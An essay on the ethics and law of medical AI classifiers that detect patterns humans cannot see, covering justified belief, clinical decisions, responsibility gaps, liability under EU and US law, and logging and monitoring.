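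Durán's diagnosis makes it hard to justify believing results based on hidden patterns, since researchers often cannot connect these to existing knowledge either. The network that predicts sex from the retina was not built on any theory of how men's and women's eyes differ. If such a theory were necessary, nobody would be justified in believing the network's answers even after it had been right about thousands of new people whose sex was on record, which seems too strict. Durán does allow that indicators come in degrees and that researchers can sometimes justify the results of pure data analysis by checking them afterwards against other knowledge.

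The reference standard may explain the difference between the two networks better than the lack of a theory does. A patient's recorded sex is a good guide to a biological trait that affects the whole body, whereas a criminal conviction is a poor guide to any bodily trait because it also depends on where people live, what the law forbids and whom the police arrest. A classifier's record of predicting convictions accurately therefore cannot justify a belief about any underlying trait.

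Durán also notes that a system may be reliable only locally. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, succeeded in the United States according to Durán, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This mismatch does not by itself show that Watson was unreliable there, because the local doctors were not an independent reference standard. They may have had different drugs available or followed different guidelines, and some of them may have been wrong. But a hospital in either country would still have needed evidence from its own patients before believing Watson's advice.

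Background knowledge can support a classifier without explaining what it detects. Cardiologists know that diseases of the heart muscle can affect its pumping and its electrical behaviour, so it is unsurprising that an ECG contains some sign of a weak heart, even one they cannot find themselves. Together with external validation, this is a good reason to believe that the software detects something about the heart. The unexplained liver pattern that Holland and colleagues found on CT scans has much less support. Until researchers know whether it comes from the liver or from the way hospitals scan very ill people, its record justifies only the belief that patients who have it are more likely to become ill.

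## May a physician act on a result that no one can explain?

A doctor who has good reason to believe that a patient is at risk still has to decide whether to order more tests, start a treatment or wait. Durán and Jongsma argue that justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Véliz and colleagues, who criticise other parts of their argument, agree on this point. An algorithm's diagnosis may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying her in giving chemotherapy, because the patient might be too frail for it or might not want it.

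Doctors often treat diseases that the patient probably does not have. For example, a 10% chance of a dangerous infection can be a good reason to give antibiotics. In such a case the doctor needs a justified belief about the size of the risk, but does not need one that the patient is infected.

### One prediction, two treatments

Durán and Jongsma's main example is an algorithm that predicts whether a preterm baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When the algorithm predicts an increased risk, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and these doctors want to be sure the baby is developing the infection before they treat it. The first group will treat some babies who would never have become ill, and the second will treat some too late.

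A small calculation shows how both groups can accept the same prediction. Let *p* be the probability that the baby will develop sepsis, *C* the harm done by unnecessary antibiotics, and *H* the extra harm done by waiting when the baby does develop it. Treating immediately has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected harm of *pH*. Treating is therefore better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

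A doctor who thinks that waiting is 19 times as harmful as unnecessary antibiotics will treat any baby whose risk is above 5%. A doctor who thinks it is only four times as harmful will wait unless the risk is above 20%. If the algorithm gives a risk of 10%, the first doctor treats and the second waits. Out of 100 such babies, the first doctor gives 90 antibiotics they did not need, and the second lets 10 fall ill before treating them.

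Research could settle part of this disagreement, for instance by measuring how much damage a delay does, but not how much a small harm to many babies matters compared with a grave harm to a few. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors and patients may have different values, and that medicine has long-running disputes about which risks are acceptable and even whether certain illnesses exist. They see no convincing way for an algorithm to make these trade-offs by itself.

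The doctors would still disagree if they could follow every step of the computation, so opacity does not cause their disagreement. A more accurate algorithm would do more to help them agree, since both would treat a baby with a 90% risk and neither would treat one with a 1% risk. But an explanation might give them another option, such as replacing a feeding line if they knew that the alert reflected an early infection around it.

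### What a patient is owed

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, a patient with advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter is born in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would be better, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, and nobody can explain why. The algorithm aims to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Bob recommends palliative care because the algorithm's recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' unaided judgement.

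The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause Alice severe suffering, in which case she might change her mind. It may have predicted that she would die before the birth even with chemotherapy. Or it may have given less weight to six uncomfortable months than she does. Bob does not know which, so he risks imposing a choice on her whether he follows the algorithm or ignores it.

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a treatment should fit the patient's values and that the patient should be able to see why it does, not just have good evidence that it does. They describe a doctor who tells a patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and recommends the treatment that is in fact best for her. The patient has good reason to believe him, but he has still made a decision that should have been hers.

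One proposed remedy, which the ethicist Rosalind McDougall calls value-flexible AI, is to ask patients about their preferences and give the answers to the algorithm. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that any practical questionnaire could cover everything that matters to people. It might omit the birth of a grandchild, and a patient's priorities can change overnight if she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

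They also think a transparent algorithm would give Alice the wrong kind of information. It would show how the program reached its recommendation, but she needs to know whether palliative care suits her. They propose a second program that would write arguments for the first program's recommendation and state what a patient would have to value for each argument to work. The arguments would not have to describe how the first program works. For Alice, the second program might write that chemotherapy would add only six months and cause moderate discomfort. Bob would check the medical facts, and Alice could reply that six months is exactly what she wants.

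Bob can do his part only if he can check those facts. If the six-month estimate came from a pattern humans cannot see, he could not confirm it from the scan, and a well-written argument might make both of them more confident in the estimate than its track record justifies.

Much of Alice's difficulty comes from the form of the output. If the program had given her the probability of surviving six months with and without chemotherapy, and the probability of severe side effects, she could have weighed these herself without knowing how it calculated them. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that a lack of choice, not opacity, threatens patients' autonomy. In their view, a system should list several suitable treatments, and either the system or the physician should describe the risks of each. Physicians would then have to explain what the options would mean for the patient, but not how the algorithm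 works.

Muralidharan and colleagues point out that some products already make value-laden recommendations, such as Watson for Oncology, which sorts treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". They also suspect that someone should be able to justify an algorithm's factual claims, but leave that question open. Their argument is convincing against systems that recommend treatments, but much less so against systems that only predict what each treatment would do.

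### Does an unexplained diagnosis make care worse?

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors owe patients an explanation of the diagnosis as well as the treatment. Patients sometimes deny bad news because they lack information, and a doctor who can explain the diagnosis may persuade them to accept treatment. An informative explanation also treats the patient with respect. Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to persevere with treatment despite side effects when their doctors answer all their questions.

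Chan therefore thinks doctors should generally avoid black boxes, with two exceptions. One is when a patient's condition is so desperate that there is little to lose. The other is what Chan calls "co-pilot" use, in which the program, like a spellchecker, suggests something the doctor missed and the doctor then confirms it independently. This second exception matters because doctors make diagnostic errors. Chan cites a US National Academies estimate that such errors affect 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care each year and contribute to about 10% of patient deaths.

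A doctor may be able to confirm a diagnosis with another test even when she cannot see the hidden pattern in the original image. When ECG software flags a weak heart, an echocardiogram can show whether the heart is weak. The doctor acts on the unexplained result only by ordering a harmless scan, and she can explain her diagnosis from that scan. But no test can confirm now that a healthy person will develop a disease in ten years, so under Chan's rule a doctor should not use such a prediction to choose a treatment.

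The obvious objection is London's comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody knows why it works. Chan replies that doctors do know why they are prescribing it. They know that the patient has unstable moods, that lithium helped similar patients in trials, and how often it helped. With a black box, they do not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

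This distinction is weaker for the ECG software, because its trials give a doctor much the same kind of knowledge she has about lithium. Chan's reply works better against a program that combines small pieces of data from many sources to recommend a treatment no one has tested for the patient's disease.

The doctor could tell a patient with a positive ECG result that about 30% of such patients in one large test had a weak heart, and that a scan will show whether he is one of them. If he asks what in the ECG led to the result, she has to say that nobody knows. Chan quotes researchers who found that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits ignorance and promises to find out than in one who dismisses the question. Here the doctor can promise to find out whether the patient's heart is weak, but she can't promise to find out what in the ECG led to the result.

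### The responsibility gap

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour on an X-ray may be malignant. A program with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the program several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

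People usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if that person knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets these conditions. A radiologist who acts on an unexplained result cannot know that it is one of the program's rare errors. The programmers do not know either, and the program is not the kind of thing that people can blame.

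Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. One argument is that if a program's 97.5% accuracy meets the accepted standard of care, nobody did anything wrong in the other 2.5% of cases. Lang and colleagues reply that this assumes meeting the standard makes the harm permissible. Ezio Di Nucci argues instead that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for it. Lang and colleagues answer that many people had a part in the outcome, and that the radiologist weighed his own opinion against better evidence rather than simply handing over the decision.

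The gap in responsibility may nevertheless be smaller than it looks. A hospital that buys a program with a known error rate chooses to expose its patients to that risk. People can blame the hospital if it failed to examine the evidence, consider alternatives or use the program on suitable patients. Nobody could have known which patients the program would misclassify, but the same is true of every imperfect medical test.

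### Is a classifier like an MRI scanner?

Durán and Jongsma respond to the concern about a responsibility gap by arguing that physicians can be responsible for using medical AI just as they are for using an MRI scanner. Most physicians could not fully explain how a scanner works, but they understand and control it well enough to be responsible for its use, including when it causes mistakes. Durán and Jongsma also cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people should not demand more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers, whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect either.

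The comparison with an MRI scanner shows that a person can be responsible for using a device without understanding it. But a radiologist can inspect the scanner's image and see if it is blurred because the patient moved. If the image shows a tumour, the radiologist can check its shape, compare it with an earlier scan and ask a colleague to look. Physicists and engineers also know how the scanner turns radio signals into a picture, even if its user does not. When a classifier relies on a pattern humans cannot see, the doctor gets an answer such as "high risk", and the original image does not help her judge it.

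A blood test is a closer comparison. The doctor receives a number that she cannot check by looking at the blood. She can still be responsible for ordering the test, interpreting the result and repeating the test if the result seems odd. Laboratories check their machines with samples whose values they already know, much as researchers check a classifier against a reference standard. But chemists know what reaction the machine measures and which substances can interfere with it, so they have a good idea of where to look for the cause when a result is wrong.

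*Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang's 2021 commentary on Durán and Jongsma's article, is about that difference. Lang accepts the MRI comparison and agrees that reliability can justify trust. But he objects that deciding whom to blame leaves part of the problem unsolved, because victims are also owed an effort to stop the same thing from happening to others. Hospitals reduce errors by investigating what went wrong and changing the system. Lang asks whether, if a program is 97% accurate and nobody can find out why it fails the other 3% of patients, everyone must simply accept that those patients will keep being harmed. Retraining the program on its mistakes may not fix the problem, or may fix it only after many more mistakes.

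He and his colleagues later described a case that shows what an ordinary investigation can achieve. A New York hospital sent home a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. Because people could see which step had failed, the hospital was able to change its discharge policy and require staff to complete additional checklists.

Investigators can sometimes reduce a classifier's errors without understanding its computation. If most of the errors come from one scanner or one group of patients, the hospital can stop using the classifier for those cases. This works only if the failures share a feature that people can recognise and have recorded. When a classifier misses visible melanomas, a dermatologist can look for features they share. But when the classifier is looking for a pattern that people cannot see, the images it gets wrong may share a feature that no one would notice.

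### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved share responsibility for harms even if they are not to blame. They divide the responsibility gap into four parts and assign each to whoever seems best placed to take it.

| Part of the gap | The question it leaves | Who should take responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Who should foresee where the program will fail? | Developers and their companies |
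| Explanatory | Who should tell the patient why the program gave this result? | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective | Who should answer for harm that has occurred? | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Corrective | Who should prevent the same error from recurring? | Developers and their companies |

The radiologist might tell the patient or family that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the resulting costs. The developers would keep studying the errors and improving the program. Lang and colleagues argue that the radiologist, the hospital and the developers all chose to use or sell something whose mistakes they would not understand, knowing that some patients would suffer. Lang and colleagues call refusing to take responsibility wrong but not blameworthy, borrowing an idea from the philosopher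 Shlomo Cohen.

This proposal seems to answer the retrospective question well, since anyone can apologise and a hospital can pay compensation. It is less helpful for the explanatory and corrective questions. A clinician who accepts responsibility for explaining a result still cannot explain it, and a company that promises to correct an error may be unable to. It is also unclear why a company would volunteer for a costly duty if nobody may blame it for refusing. The proposal probably needs the support of contracts or liability law.

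### Duties before anything goes wrong

In their reply to the commentaries, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe what this involves in *Responsibility beyond design*. They start from a list of ten activities that trainee radiologists must master before working unsupervised. The list does not explicitly mention technical skills, so they add six duties for physicians who use AI on medical images. They expect some of these systems to identify malignant tissue from features no human can perceive, so it matters how well each duty works for hidden patterns.

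| Duty | What the physician does | What changes if the pattern is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Report uncertainty | Tells patients the error rates and how far earlier tests apply to them | This may be most of what the physician can say about the result |
| Judge whether outputs are reasonable | Questions absurd results, such as prostate cancer on a brain scan | Plausible mistakes are much harder to notice |
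| Understand the input data | Checks its quality and where it came from | An image may look normal but differ in a way that affects the classifier |
| Watch for declining skill | Keeps practising without the system | Practice preserves other skills but does not reveal the pattern |
| Know the system's task | Remembers that a negative result rules out at most one disease | Nothing |
| Monitor accuracy over time | Looks for changes after updates, or signs of hacking | The physician needs a reference standard, which may take years |

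Patients could do some of this checking themselves. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and so should be given information about the data, possible bias, the system's performance and the division of work between people and machines. Sand and colleagues support this but object that it leaves too much to the patient, who is not an expert.

An individual physician cannot easily monitor accuracy either. Suppose a classifier's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and a doctor sees ten patients a year who turn out to have the disease. She would expect two misses a year instead of one. But even at the old rate, there would be two or more in about one year out of four, so she could not tell that anything had changed. A hospital that combined the records of 50 such doctors would expect about 100 misses instead of 50, which would be obvious. The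 duty to monitor therefore makes more sense for institutions than for individuals, though doctors still have to order the tests that reveal the misses.

### When the doctor disagrees with the classifier

Chan suggests that a doctor who disagrees with a program should consult a colleague. If she still disagrees, she may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient decide. Lang and colleagues are less confident in second opinions, because a colleague may share the doctor's biases, and programs may become so accurate that consulting more people does not help.

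The case of the deferential radiologist looks different once belief and action are separated. Suppose that half of tumours like this one are malignant, that the radiologist is right 85% of the time and the program 90% of the time for both kinds of tumour, and that their mistakes are independent. If the radiologist thinks the tumour is malignant and the program classifies it as benign, the odds of cancer are

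(0.85 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.90) = 0.63,

which is a probability of 39%. If they tend to make the same mistakes and are both wrong in 5% of cases, the probability is 33%. The radiologist should accept that the tumour is probably benign. He should also recommend a biopsy, because a one-in-three chance of cancer is far too high to ignore. His mistake was to treat the more accurate opinion as a decision about what to do.

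When a classifier detects a pattern that doctors cannot see, a doctor may think she disagrees with it when she has no evidence against it. If a trace looks normal to cardiologists whether or not the heart is weak, its normal appearance should hardly change the probability of a weak heart. Chan permits doctors to follow their own judgement, but this would be bad advice if that judgement rested on the trace alone. The British mammography study shows the danger, since its human panels overruled the system on 93 women who did have cancer.

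What a doctor already knows about a patient can greatly affect how to act on a result. If a patient's age and symptoms suggest a 0.5% risk of a weak heart, a positive result from the Mayo Clinic's ECG network raises that risk to about 3%. If they suggest a 20% risk, the same result raises it to about 60%. A doctor could reasonably decide not to worry the first patient and to scan the second urgently, although both tested positive.

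This calculation assumes that the doctor's evidence is independent of the network's, but nobody can be sure of that when the pattern is hidden. Networks can tell a person's sex from an ECG, for example. If a network's result already reflects the fact that a patient is male, a doctor who raises her estimate because he is male counts the same evidence twice. Researchers could check for this by measuring how often positive results are correct in men and women separately, and in patients with and without symptoms. The doctor could then use the figure for patients like hers.

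### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A physician who has no independent opinion about an image may find it easiest to accept the classifier's result. Sand and colleagues warn of automation bias (excessive reliance on automated systems) and deskilling (loss of ability through lack of practice). Radiologists become more accurate with training and experience, and they will get less of both if programs read most of the images.

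Doctors do not always follow the software. In both the EAGLE trial and the Taiwanese one, at least half of the patients with a positive ECG result had no echocardiogram, even though their doctors knew the result. There may have been good reasons not to scan some of them.

Too much trust in negative results would be harder to notice. Suppose that 100 patients have weak hearts, and that doctors without the software would find 60 of them from symptoms and medical history. The software flags 86 and misses 14. If doctors scan everyone it flags and still find the usual 60% of those it misses, they will find about 94 patients. If negative results reassure them so much that they find only two of the 14, they will find 88. That is still far better than 60, but doctors without the software would have found about six of the patients who go undiagnosed.

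Doctors who rely on software to detect a pattern they never could see themselves could still lose the ability to recognise a weak heart from breathlessness, swollen ankles and a careful conversation. A hospital might not notice until it had to switch the software off, perhaps because a new ECG machine had made its results unreliable. It could find out earlier by asking doctors to record, before they see the software's result, whether they would order a scan. If the share of weak hearts they identify this way falls from year to year among similar patients, they are losing the skill.

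## Who is legally answerable when the classifier is wrong?

A doctor, hospital or developer may voluntarily take responsibility for a mistake, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to prove a legal claim against one of them. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on abdominal CT scans ordered for other reasons, to look for pancreatic cancers too early for any radiologist to see. Its developer reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. One in a thousand of the people scanned has such a cancer.

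Clara has a pancreatic tumour, but the classifier gives her a negative result. Eighteen months later her doctors find the cancer, which is now too advanced to remove. David is healthy but gets a positive result, and a biopsy to look for a tumour causes severe inflammation of his pancreas.

Claims against physicians and hospitals normally require proof of negligence. A claim against the developer may instead fall under strict liability, which requires the patient to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

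| Defendant | What Clara must prove | What David must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | A competent doctor would have investigated further, and this would have changed the outcome | A competent doctor would not have done the biopsy, or would have given him a proper warning first |
| Hospital | A member of staff was negligent, or the hospital chose, installed or monitored the classifier carelessly, and this harmed her | The same, with harm from the false alarm |
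| Developer | The classifier was less safe than people had a right to expect, and this harmed her | The same, with harm from the false alarm |

### Physicians and the standard of care

In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent physician in the same field would have done. Clara cannot show this from the scan alone, because a competent radiologist would have seen nothing either.

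She has a better claim if she also had symptoms, such as weight loss and newly diagnosed diabetes, and her doctor dismissed them because of the negative result. Suppose the symptoms put her risk at 10%. The negative result lowers that to about 1.2%, which is still 12 times the average for people scanned at the hospital. Her lawyer could argue that a competent doctor would have kept looking.

David's claim depends on what his doctor did after the alarm. Fewer than 2% of this classifier's alarms are correct, so a competent doctor would probably have ordered another kind of scan before doing a needle biopsy of David's pancreas. If the doctor told him only that the software had found signs of cancer, David could also argue that he never gave informed consent to the biopsy.

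*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that current law encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A physician who follows the standard of care is usually safe from liability, even if the software correctly advised something else. But the standard can change. If most hospitals began investigating every alarm from a classifier like this one, a doctor who ignored an alarm could be negligent even if the scan looked normal.

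### What mock jurors think

American juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably, so researchers have tested how people judge doctors who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who harmed a patient after receiving an AI system's advice on a drug dose. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose. Participants were therefore more tolerant of doctors who followed unconventional advice than Price and colleagues' account of the law would suggest.

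In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share rose to about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. It fell to about half when participants also learned that half of the system's alarms were false.

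Bleeds and lung cancers are visible, so participants could reasonably think that the alarm should have made the radiologist look again. Looking again would not help with a pattern that humans cannot see. Jurors might excuse a doctor who ignored the alarm for that reason, or they might think that someone who cannot see the pattern should not overrule the software. These experiments do not show which view jurors would take, but they suggest that a doctor who ignored this classifier should tell the jury that more than 98% of its alarms are false.

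### Proving that the mistake mattered

Even if Clara proves negligence, she also has to prove that it harmed her. Suppose that 40% of patients survive when doctors find this cancer at the time of the first scan, and 10% survive when they find it 18 months later. Of 100 patients diagnosed late, 60 would die even without the delay, 30 die because of it, and 10 survive. If Clara dies, the probability that the delay killed her is 30 out of 90, or one in three.

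Courts that require causation to be more likely than not would reject a claim for her death. Some American states instead allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, which here is 30 percentage points.

Clara also has to show that a correct alarm would have led to a diagnosis. This is difficult because doctors cannot see the pattern, so they would have found nothing when they checked the scan, and another test might also have missed a tumour that small. David does not have this problem because he can show that he would not have had the biopsy without the alarm.

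### When the hospital is at fault

Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and can also be negligent themselves. Clara and David might show that the hospital bought the classifier without checking its accuracy on similar patients, or kept using it after a new scanner had changed its error rates. People can understand and document these mistakes without knowing what the classifier detects.

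In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with such claims by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members thought the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, national law still governs negligence claims against European hospitals and physicians.

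### Europe's new rules for developers

Patients have gained more legal protection against developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. It covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Classifiers on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

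Many countries were going to miss the deadline. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as having finished putting the directive into national law, and 13 countries as having made no significant progress. That count leaves out Germany, which published its law on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People normally cannot bring claims against private companies directly under a directive until it becomes national law. Patients in late countries may therefore have to rely on older law, which national courts must interpret as closely to the directive as they can.

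Suppose Clara and David live in Germany and the classifier went on sale in 2027. Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single mistake hardly proves a defect, because the developer had disclosed that the classifier would miss 10% of cancers and flag 5% of healthy people. A later version that would have found Clara's cancer does not prove one either, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

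Clara therefore needs evidence about other patients. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Under the German draft, this could include technical documentation, test materials, monitoring data and even documents that the developer would have to compile for the case (Mondaq, *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*). The final act also covers evidence held by third parties, such as suppliers and supervisory authorities (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Clara could presumably use this to seek the hospital's data without suing the hospital.

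Suppose these records show that 20 people with pancreatic cancer were scanned on the same older scanner as Clara, and that the classifier missed eight of them. At the advertised rate, it should have missed about two, and the chance of it missing eight or more would be about one in 2,400. But if Clara's expert had searched 50 groups of patients to find this one, the chance of a result this extreme in at least one group would be about 2%, so the court should ask how the expert chose the group.

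This would be good evidence of a defect, even though nobody knows why the classifier fails on that scanner. It also bears on causation. If the true miss rate is 40% instead of the advertised 10%, the defect accounts for three-quarters of the misses on that scanner. If the rate had risen only to 15%, the defect would account for a third of them, and a properly working classifier would probably have missed Clara's cancer too.

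The same calculation applies to David. If the classifier flagged 12% of healthy people on his scanner instead of 5%, about 58% of the false alarms would be due to the defect. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, so the developer could not owe David less by blaming his doctor for a hasty biopsy.

### Presumptions and defences

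The directive also contains presumptions that help patients who lack such clear evidence. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, but a missed cancer looks just like one of the classifier's expected errors.

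Under the most relevant presumption, a patient who faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The recitals (introductory explanations) in the text published by the Council of the European Union mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as reasons for finding excessive difficulties. Clara has a very strong case for such difficulties, since even the developer cannot explain the classifier's result. But she still has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the classifier's opacity is not evidence that it works badly.

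The developer can try to rebut any presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence should fail for Clara's scanner, even if the developer argues that failures in a hidden pattern are undiscoverable, because testing the classifier on enough scans from that machine would have revealed the high miss rate without explaining it. The defence is more plausible when the classifier fails in a group of patients that nobody had reason to examine separately.

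Time limits could matter for classifiers that predict illness many years ahead. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear and the patient could not sue earlier. Within that period, patients have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A patient who falls ill ten years after a false negative may therefore still have a claim, provided the evidence has been kept.

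### The American test of independent review

American developers face different rules. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

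A program that recommends a drug based on a patient's kidney function and a published guideline could meet this condition, since a doctor can check both. Clara's classifier could not, because doctors cannot see the pattern it uses and so cannot review it. It would also fail an earlier condition, which excludes any software intended to analyse a medical image or an ECG signal. Classifiers that do either are therefore medical devices even if a doctor could check every answer. The independent-review condition matters more for programs that find hidden patterns in laboratory results or written records.

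The FDA issued guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to some programs that give a single recommendation, but the agency cannot remove conditions that Congress wrote into the statute. Describing how a neural network was trained would help a doctor judge its record, but would not let her check the basis of Clara's result.

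FDA review does not always protect a developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. For most AI devices, the developer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left much more room for claims about devices reviewed this way. Clara might still struggle with such a claim, because American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and many states require patients to show that a safer design was feasible.

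### Oversight by people who cannot see the error

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates systems before they cause harm. Developers of high-risk systems must document how they built and tested them, tell users about the systems' accuracy and limitations, and make the systems log events automatically. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the systems and must monitor how they work. A cancer classifier would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

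The European Union's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to notice anomalies, avoid relying too much on the output, interpret it correctly and override it. A radiologist can do some of this for Clara's classifier. She can notice that it has processed the wrong patient's scan or flagged half the people scanned on Monday, and she can override it. But she cannot tell from Clara's scan whether the result is wrong and should be overridden.

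A hospital might nevertheless point to the radiologist's review as its safeguard. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that required human review often works as a "liability shield", because it shifts the blame to the person who approved a decision. They write about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and argue that real oversight requires information about why a system proposes something, enough time to evaluate it and the authority to refuse. Clara's radiologist could have the time and the authority, but nobody can tell her why the classifier reached its result. It would be unfair to blame her for missing an error that the hospital knew she could not see.

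These duties do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some systems for emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that a pending revision of the medical device rules could change how the Act applies to these devices.

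The delay also weakens the new liability rules. Courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. Until August 2028, a patient cannot rely on the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices to obtain this presumption, although she may still be able to rely on other safety rules.

### A right to an explanation

Clara and David may want an explanation even if they do not sue. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes a cancer classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

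Data protection law can also require a company to explain an automated decision. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as too low. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company that assessed her had used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which would decide what she could see.

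This right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it would not normally apply to Clara or David if a radiologist had meaningfully reviewed their cases. But the same court had ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as a solely automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. If the hospital sent everyone with a positive result for further tests without a real review, David could argue that the right applied to him.

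The explanation probably would not help him. An applicant for a phone contract can understand that a higher income would have changed her score, but David might learn that the classifier would have labeled him healthy if several thousand pixels had been slightly darker. He still would not know whether the classifier had detected anything in his pancreas. The hospital could help him more by telling him how often its alarms are wrong and why his doctor chose a biopsy.

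### What logs, monitoring and testing can do

If no one can notice an error in a single result, people have to look for errors in the records of many patients. In Clara's case, a useful log would record the classifier's score, the threshold, the software version, the scanner, and whether a doctor saw the result before deciding what to do. If the hospital also kept the scan and the developer kept that version of the software, an investigator could run the software on the scan again and find out whether the result came from the classifier or from a mistake in transferring the image.

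Under the AI Act, developers and hospitals must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is much too short here, since Clara's cancer appeared after 18 months. Developers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, which would show how they tested the classifier but not what it did with her scan. Hospitals should probably keep the log for as long as they keep the scan.

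Monitoring must also find the missed cancers. Checking a random sample of negative results would be impractical, because only about one in 9,500 is wrong. A hospital could instead compare its old results with a regional cancer registry, which would include Clara's cancer even if another hospital had diagnosed it.

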